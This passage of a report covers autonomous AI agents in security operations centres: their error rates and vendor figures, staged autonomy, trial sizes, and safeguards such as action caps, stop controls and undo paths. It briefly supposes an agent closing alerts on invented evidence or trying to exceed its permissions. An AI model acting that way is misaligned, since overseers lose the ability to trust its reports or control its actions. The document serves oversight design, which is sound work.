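Microsoft could truthfully report 99% even though half the actions at most of these companies would be wrong. The numbers are invented, but base rates do differ between companies. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* makes a similar point, and notes that Microsoft has published no false positive rate for attack disruption in use. It treats the 99% as a design target and says the results at a particular company depend on what its staff do.

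### From containing devices to isolating them

Containing an account does not stop a malicious program that is already running on a laptop. In May 2026, Microsoft announced a preview in which attack disruption can isolate the laptop itself. Defender could already contain a suspect device automatically, but the two actions work differently:

| | Containing a device | Isolating a device |
|---|---|---|
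| **What blocks the traffic** | Other computers that run Defender | The suspect device |
| **Suspect device without Defender** | Works | Doesn't work |
| **Laptop away from the office** | Little effect until it returns | Works |
| **Device switched off** | The block stays in place | Defender retries for up to three days |
| **Devices covered** | Includes devices that the company doesn't manage | Employees' workstations only |

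Isolating a laptop cuts nearly all of its connections, so it stops more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. Microsoft limits the harm by excluding servers and automatically releasing devices after a time.

Microsoft illustrates the new action with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee had opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to download more code. Two detectors raised alerts in the same second. Defender selected the laptop for isolation 102 seconds later and finished isolating it after 128 seconds. Nobody at QNET had to act in that time, and Microsoft observed no further malicious activity.

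The 128 seconds start with the alert. In Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22 and the alerts came at 09:23, so the attacker may already have had most of an hour. A person would almost certainly have taken longer than two minutes to respond to the alerts, though Microsoft can only guess what the attacker would have done with the extra time. One success is also not enough to estimate how often Defender isolates the wrong laptop.

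Analysts can't always undo an action in practice, despite the promise that they can. According to trackr.live, Microsoft warns that a laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN can't reach Defender's central service once it is isolated. An analyst's release command may then not reach the laptop. A SOC should look for this kind of problem in a drill.

### When a correct detection causes damage

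An outside test shows that containment can do great harm even when the detection is correct. Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an attacker working through many of them. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Defender's automatic actions disabled all 18, including the administrator's, and made the network's central account system inaccessible.

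Each of these actions could count as correct in a precision figure, because the accounts did show signs of an attack. The harm came from disabling so many of them, and a real attacker might provoke such a response on purpose. A limit on the number of accounts disabled in an hour would have reduced the damage, and excluding one emergency administrator account would have left someone able to repair it.

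Enriquez's network was much smaller than a company's, so the test does not show that Defender would disable thousands of accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It advises customers to keep attack disruption on, because even minutes of delay can be harmful, and to exclude particular users or devices if necessary. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, agreed that automatic response is useful, especially for organisations with small security teams, but said they have to tune it carefully.

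Enriquez also described a real incident from spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise Defender had done this, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. The containment worked, but it caused an emergency that a clear notification could have prevented.

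### Canale's containment experiment

Canale fed a language model's verdicts on the alerts into a program that simulated the response, and he applied different policies to the same 73 attacks. Unlike Microsoft's cases, his experiment can therefore show what would have happened under human review, at least in simulation.

Under the first policy, an analyst reviewed every alert after a delay typical of working hours. Under the automatic policy, the system isolated the account or machine at once if the model called an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts that the model called benign, and sent the rest to an analyst. Canale found:

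| | Analysts review every alert | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks contained** | 32 | 17 |
| **Median time to containment** | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| **Reviews a day** | 76 | 6 |

Automatic response was about 20 minutes faster and needed 92% fewer reviews, but it contained only about half as many attacks. The times come from different sets of attacks. The 17 attacks that the automatic policy contained may have been easier to recognise, so analysts might also have handled those faster than their median time.

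Autonomous closure was probably the main reason for the missed attacks. In Canale's triage tests on the same simulated days, it had already hidden 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks. A SOC could let an agent isolate machines but not close alerts, though Canale did not test this combination. If analysts reviewed everything the agent did not act on, they should contain nearly as many attacks as before, and some of them sooner. The agent would save them far fewer reviews than if it also closed alerts, perhaps 16 of the 76 a day if each action replaced one review.

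The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, of which two hit legitimate activity. One kind of mistake was isolating an engineer who was dealing with an emergency. A stricter policy that required a confidence of 0.95 took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were mistaken. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, these rates amount to three mistakes in 24 actions for the automatic policy and two in 21 for the stricter one. A difference of one mistake is too small to show that the stricter threshold makes actions safer.

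Canale reports no wrongful actions for the simulated analysts. Real analysts do take wrongful actions, as Microsoft's phishing trial showed, so the comparison probably makes human review look better than it is.

### The same agent with fewer attacks

About 88% of the actions under the automatic policy were right, but the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, which Canale himself warns is far more than a real organisation would face. Suppose a company has one attack every ten days and everything else stays the same:

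| | Canale's simulation | One attack every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks a day** | 49 | 0.1 |
| **Correct actions a day** | 14 | 0.03 |
| **Wrongful actions a day** | 2 | 2 |
| **Share of actions that are right** | 88% | 1.4% |

The company would see about 70 actions for each correct one. With the stricter threshold, about 2% would be right.

This is an illustration that Canale did not test. It assumes that the agent takes as many correct actions per attack as before, and that harmless activity causes two wrongful actions a day however many attacks there are. The second assumption may be too harsh, because Canale deliberately added activity that resembles attacks. If an ordinary company had a tenth as many wrongful actions, about 13% of the agent's actions would be correct. But a real company's logs are less complete, which could lead to more mistakes.

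Whether an agent with a precision of 1.4% should act also depends on how much its mistakes cost and how much its correct actions save. At the invented prices used earlier for a laptop, two wrongful isolations a day would cost $600, and stopping attacks early would save about $575, so the agent would roughly break even. On the payment server, where the threshold was 80%, it would cost far more than it saved.

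Microsoft's 99% is demanding for a company with few attacks. To meet it, an agent that takes 0.03 correct actions a day, as in this calculation, could make only about one wrongful action every nine years. No such company could check that claim from its own records in a reasonable time, so it has to rely on evidence from many organisations. How vendors collect that evidence is therefore especially important.

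### Millions of alerts closed without review

The best published figures from a working SOC are for alerts closed autonomously. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos, which monitors many customers' networks. Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, about 1.9 million, before an analyst saw them. The reported false negative rate was 1.36%.

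AACT is a conventional machine learning program that predicts what an analyst would do. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts recently investigated the same type of alert, both at that customer and elsewhere. It also checks how they judged other alerts about the same account or machine, and how long ago the type last appeared. It combines these into a score between 0 and 1 and closes alerts that fall below a threshold. If analysts start finding real attacks behind a type of alert that was previously harmless, the scores for that type rise without retraining.

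A false negative here is an alert that deserved investigation but that AACT closed. Of 1.2 million alerts over six months, analysts investigated about 162,000 and AACT closed about 729,000. If the 1.36% false negative rate applies to the alerts that deserved investigation, AACT wrongly closed about 2,200 alerts, or about one in 330 of its closures. That is about 12 a day across all customers. Auditing closed alerts would be practical, since a random sample of 3,000 should contain about nine mistakes.

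The effect on security could be smaller than 12 wrongly closed alerts a day suggests. Investigations contained about five alerts on average, so when AACT wrongly closes one, analysts may still see another from the same attack. The most useful figure would be the number of attacks for which AACT closed every alert.

It could also be larger, because AACT is trained and scored on analysts' decisions. If analysts habitually dismiss a type of alert that occasionally comes from a real attack, AACT learns to dismiss it too, and no error appears in the statistics. Turcotte and colleagues reduce one version of this problem by leaving out AACT's own closures when they train new versions, so that the program doesn't treat its earlier guesses as confirmed answers.

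On a public set of simulated attacks with known causes, the method removed 95% of the alerts but missed 9% of those that came from attacks. A simple rule based only on how often each type of alert had been malicious removed the same number and missed 12%. The settings differed from those in the live system, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the live system's 1.36%, but it suggests that the lower rate should not be assumed elsewhere.

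Without AACT, analysts would probably have had much more work. If each closure saved an analyst just one minute, the system saved more than 31,000 hours in six months. Two of the three researchers work for Sophos, which sells the monitoring service, but they have given buyers much more to examine than most vendors do.

### What other vendors count

In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber announced an agent that contains stolen accounts in as little as 21 seconds. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the average is under two minutes, and the model ran alongside human analysts before it acted alone. *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds*, also from Blackpoint, adds that analysts limit what the agent may do and receive its lower-confidence cases. These precautions are sensible, but the speed of an action doesn't show whether it was right. Blackpoint describes its testing as rigorous, though there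 is no known public count of the agent's wrongful actions.

TechIntelPro reports that agents at Red Canary, another security company, have completed more than 2.5 million investigations with a "99.6% customer-validated true positive rate". A true positive rate is normally the share of real attacks that are detected. But customers can confirm only the threats that Red Canary reports to them, so the number is probably precision, the share of reported threats that are real. If so, it excludes any attacks the agents dismissed. Having customers judge the results is still better than having the vendor do it.

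Rapid7 (2025) reports a 99.93% closure rate for benign alerts and applies it to "more than 8 trillion weekly alerts". The 8 trillion are presumably raw events, because if they were alerts in the ordinary sense, the remaining 0.07% would leave billions for people to read each week. It is therefore unclear what the percentage covers.

The five records compare as follows:

| | Actions or decisions | Reported errors | Who judged |
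|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | No public total known | At most 1% of detections | Microsoft |
| **Canale** | 16 containments a day | 2 a day | The simulation, where the truth is known |
| **Turcotte and colleagues** | About 1.9 million closures | 1.36% false negatives | Sophos analysts |
| **Blackpoint** | No public total known | None known | Unclear |
| **Red Canary** | More than 2.5 million investigations | 0.4%, probably of reported threats | Customers |

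The only count of wrongful containments in the table comes from a simulation, and the better commercial figures don't show that a language model agent would do as well. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on recorded investigations from working SOCs. A team of specialised agents had a false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. In the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, the team's rate would mean about 425 false alarms a day. The paper's description of how the rate was calculated is ambiguous, and newer models would probably do better, but 14.2% is far above the 0.001% needed for a precision of 99%.

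Vendors could publish much better evidence from records they already keep. Defender lists every containment action and every release, and Blackpoint documents each action its agent takes. Someone would also have to record why each release happened, because analysts release accounts and laptops after cleaning up a real attack as well as after a wrongful containment. For each type of action, a vendor could then report how many it took, how many its customers judged wrongful, and how long people stayed locked out.

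## Granting autonomy in stages and taking it back

Until vendors publish such counts, an organisation has to collect its own evidence, which it can do fairly safely by extending the agent's authority a little at a time. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand call this graduated autonomy. They recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's authority and when to reduce it after failures, but they don't say how much evidence each step requires.

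### Four stages for each kind of action

The organisation should decide on autonomy for one action at a time and specify which alerts can trigger it. "Isolate a laptop after an alert from this rule" is narrow enough to test. An agent that has correctly quarantined thousands of emails hasn't shown that it can safely isolate a server.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | Evidence needed to move on |
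|---|---|---|---|
| **Shadow mode** | Records what it would have done | Investigate every flagged case and a sample of the rest | Error rates are below limits set in advance |
| **Prior approval** | Requests the action and waits | Approve or refuse each request | The action and its reversal both work, and approval is too slow to prevent serious damage |
| **Notice and expiry** | Acts, then notifies the on-call analyst and the user | Review every action before it expires | Wrongful actions stay within the agreed limit, and staff release people quickly |
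| **Later audit** | Acts and keeps a record | Check a random sample and every complaint | The agent keeps passing these checks |

Shadow mode tests the agent's judgement but not its actions. For example, an agent might correctly recognise an infected laptop, then isolate another machine that has since taken over the laptop's network address. During the prior approval stage, a person is watching when such a fault appears. The SOC should also measure how long approvals take. If analysts reliably answer within a few minutes, an attacker can usually do little in the meantime, and the agent may never need permission to act alone.

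The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests that organisations may want to run agents during office hours first and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. This makes mistakes easier to catch, but criminals deploy most ransomware outside office hours, when the agent is most needed. The SOC should therefore arrange for someone to release isolated laptops at night, so that the agent can eventually run then too.

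The notice and expiry stage has to work differently for closing alerts, because closures that expired would return every harmless alert to the queue. Instead, the system can automatically reopen an alert when new signals appear, while analysts review each day's closures, grouped by cause.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent has handled n independent cases without an error. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/n.

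If the agent judges 3,000 harmless alerts without flagging any, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. That takes about one day in the example SOC. To be equally confident that its miss rate is below 5%, we need to see it catch 60 real attacks in a row, which takes 20 days at three attacks a day. A company with one attack every ten days would need about 20 months. The supercomputing centre that confirmed 11 attacks in four years would need about 22 years.

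An article in VentureBeat advises SOCs to compare an agent with human decisions for 30 days. In the example SOC, that period would include about 90 attacks, enough to support a miss rate of about 3%. At the company with one attack every ten days, 30 days would include only three, and an agent that missed 60% of attacks would still have a 6% chance of catching all three.

A test that allows no errors also rejects some good agents. An agent with a false positive rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would still wrongly flag at least one of 3,000 harmless alerts about 45% of the time. The SOC can allow a few errors if it tests more cases:

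| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Harmless alerts needed to support 0.1% | Attacks needed to support 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 60 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,750 | about 95 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 | about 126 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 7,750 | about 155 |

The SOC has to choose a row before the trial begins. An agent with a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through one day without an error. If the SOC repeats the one-day trial until the agent passes, that agent has a 64% chance of passing within 20 days.

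The right limit on the agent's miss rate depends on what would happen without the agent. If a SOC leaves 60% of its alerts unread, and those alerts are as likely to be real as the others, it already misses at least 60% of attacks. An agent with a miss rate below 10% would be a large improvement, and 30 attacks without a miss are enough evidence to support that rate.

The SOC can test precision directly for actions that can do great harm. Cutting off the payment server requires a precision of 80%, and 14 correct alarms in a row would be evidence that the agent meets that requirement. If the agent raises one such alarm a year, the trial takes 14 years.

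Evidence from similar machines can sometimes shorten this. Suppose the company wants the agent to cut off the server only when ransomware is encrypting it, and expects this to happen once in 20 years. At the earlier prices, five false shutdowns would cost as much as one correct shutdown saves, so the company could accept at most one false shutdown every four years. Showing that the rule meets this limit would take 12 years without a false alarm on one server. The company could instead run the rule in shadow mode on 100 servers for about six weeks, provided the other servers do similar work and their false alarms are independent.

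### Repeated alerts, planted attacks and new versions

One day's 3,000 alerts are rarely 3,000 independent cases, because an agent tends to judge alerts with the same cause in the same way. When alerts come in groups of m with the same cause, and errors within a group have a correlation of r, the effective number of cases is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the 3,000 alerts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are worth about 545 independent alerts. A clean record then supports only an upper limit of about 0.55% on the false positive rate, which would allow more than 16 wrongful actions a day. Counting all alerts with the same cause as one is simpler and more cautious.

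A single day also leaves out monthly events such as software updates and payroll runs, so a trial should last at least a month, even if enough cases arrive sooner. VentureBeat's 30 days is a reasonable minimum, but the trial must also include enough cases.

Planted attacks can supply 60 tests in a few days. They have to differ, since 60 copies of one attack are closer to one test than to 60. The resulting limit applies only to the kinds of attack planted, and planted attacks give no information about the false positive rate. Unlike recorded alerts, though, they can show whether isolating the machine stops the tester playing the intruder.

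A new model version restarts the count, because the earlier record effectively belongs to a different agent. New instructions, data sources or detection rules can also restart it. The SOC can keep the old version running while the new one judges the same alerts in shadow mode. People can then focus on the alerts where the two disagree, and check a sample of the rest in case both make the same mistakes.

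ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a way to return to a version known to work. A vendor that changes the model without notice makes this impossible and leaves the customer relying on outdated evidence. The contract should require advance notice and let the customer keep the old version until the new one has passed its trial.

### Safeguards while the agent acts alone

Even a good trial leaves some risk, so the SOC needs safeguards that limit the harm when the agent fails:

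| Safeguard | Failure it limits |
|---|---|
| **A cap on actions per hour** | The agent repeats one mistake on many machines |
| **A list of protected systems** | The agent disconnects something the organisation can't do without |
| **An undo path the agent can't cut off** | Staff lose the access they need to reverse an action |
| **Random audits of closed alerts** | The agent closes alerts on missing or invented evidence |
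| **A stop control** | The agent keeps doing harm despite the other safeguards |

Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that the agent be unable to change its own privileges or write to the logs.

A list of protected systems becomes outdated as the organisation adds servers. It is safer to list the machines the agent may act on and treat everything else as protected, including any machine missing from the inventory.

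The undo path should use a separate administrator account and a separate route into the network. The SOC also needs to check whether other software could undo an action by accident. Microsoft warns, for example, that a script that regularly enables all current employees' accounts could reactivate one that Defender disabled during an attack.

Missed attacks are too rare among closed alerts for random audits to find many, so auditors should check whether the evidence for each closure exists and supports it. For instance, if the agent closed an impossible-traveller alert because of a travel booking, the auditor should look up the booking. If 60 audited closures in a row are well supported, probably fewer than 5% of all closures rest on missing or invented evidence.

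The NCSC advises organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may require steps beyond stopping the agent's program, such as cutting its network access and its connection to the language model. In the example SOC, stopping the agent completely would return about 2,850 alerts a day to analysts, or 475 hours of work at ten minutes each. The SOC therefore needs separate switches for containment and closure, so that it can stop wrongful isolations without losing the agent's help with triage. It also needs to decide in advance which alerts analysts will read first if closure stops.

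### When to withdraw autonomy

The SOC should set its warning levels before the agent starts to act. Suppose the agent may isolate laptops only for the detection rule that fires ten times a day. It would isolate about 2.3 laptops a day, of which about 0.4 would be harmless. These signs should lead the SOC to withdraw permission or investigate at once:

- **A jump in actions.** Eight or more isolations in a day would happen by chance only about once a year.
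- **A rise in reversals.** Eight or more wrongful isolations in a week would happen by chance less than once in two years. This count depends on analysts recording the reason for each release.
- **Complaints from users.** They are especially worrying if an employee reports a mistake that the SOC's review had missed.
- **A missed planted attack** of a kind that the agent used to catch.
- **An attempt to exceed its permissions**, even if other software blocked it.
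- **Unusual silence.** An agent that stops acting may have lost access to its logs.

A jump in the agent's actions can also mean that a real attack is spreading, so the agent should go back to asking for approval instead of switching itself off. It should also page someone who can raise the cap within minutes.

Permission should be easier to withdraw than to grant. Granting it takes evidence that the agent is good enough, but reasonable doubt should be sufficient to withdraw it. Any analyst on duty should be able to make an action require prior approval again, while only a named manager can restore autonomy, after a new trial. If the cause of the doubt could affect other actions, as a faulty model update could, those actions should all require prior approval again too.

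### What official guidance recommends

The 2025 and 2026 guidance from these agencies is advice rather than law. An organisation's regulators and contracts can impose binding duties, and a contract can require the organisation to follow a recommendation.

*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which ASD's ACSC wrote with partners including the US agency CISA, concerns scripted responses. It advises that automated actions can streamline the work of human responders but do not replace them. ContraForce's *How MSSPs Can Implement the New CISA Guidance for SIEM and SOAR* quotes its warning that a badly configured or maintained platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and isolate it. In a version for executives, ASD's ACSC (2025) adds that these platforms are not "set and forget" tools.

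The 2026 joint guidance covers AI agents of all kinds. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend:

- **Human approval** before an agent takes any action with a high impact, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.
- **Reversibility** as one of three factors, along with impact and likelihood, for deciding which safeguards an action needs.
- **Accountability** through policies that name who owns the risk and who answers for errors.

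They also suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. That adds little protection unless the agents' errors are largely independent.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out most autonomous containment, because an agent that can disable accounts already has sensitive access. The advice focuses on the harm an agent can do by acting and gives little weight to what an attacker can do while the agent waits. VentureBeat's rule that people must approve containment in every high-severity incident has the same weakness, because it would apply to ransomware, which is about as severe as an incident can be and is where delay does the most damage.

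The NCSC's advice of 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace, fits a SOC's decision better. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations to first assess how much autonomy an agent needs and, for higher-risk work, to name who is responsible for it and monitor it in real time.

The NCSC is also interested in faster defence. According to Computer Weekly, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention. But in *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. These positions are compatible if organisations judge the risk of an action after adding limits such as automatic expiry. For example, letting an agent isolate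 one laptop for four hours can be low-risk, even though letting it isolate any number of machines indefinitely is not.

NIST launched an initiative in February 2026 to develop technical standards and guidance for AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury expects the work may influence procurement requirements and what regulators look for. An organisation that records its trials now would have evidence ready if that happens.

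### A policy for the example organisation

The following policy uses the earlier prices and error rates. The agent misses 5% of attacks, so it would have only about a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row. It would probably have to improve before it could close alerts alone. Until then, it can recommend closures and sort the queue.

| Action | What the agent may do | Limits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
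| **Close an alert** | Close alone after catching 60 varied attacks without a miss; until then, recommend | Needs evidence of an innocent explanation; excludes protected systems and the rule that fires ten times a day | The alert stays open |
| **Isolate a laptop** | Act alone for the rule that fires ten times a day, once it has passed the first two stages; otherwise ask | At most five an hour; release after four hours unless an analyst extends it | The laptop stays connected, and the agent pages a second analyst |
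| **Disable an administrator** | Ask the on-call SOC manager | Never the emergency administrator account | After ten minutes, end the account's sessions and require a fresh identity check |
| **Cut off the payment server** | Ask the on-call SOC manager, who consults the payments manager | Act alone only on signs of active encryption, and only after the trial on 100 servers | After ten minutes, block the attacker's address but keep the server running |

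For laptops, the four-hour limit keeps the harm of a wrongful isolation near the $300 used to set the threshold. For alerts from other rules, the agent should request isolation only when a second, independent check also indicates an attack. If that check has the same error rates, the agent would send about eight requests a day instead of about 150, and an analyst could answer them all in under 90 minutes.

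Four rules apply to all the actions:

1. The head of the SOC grants each permission in writing and answers for the results.
2. Any analyst on duty can withdraw a permission immediately.
3. A new model version starts again in shadow mode.
4. Every permission ends after 12 months unless the head of the SOC renews it on the basis of that year's figures.
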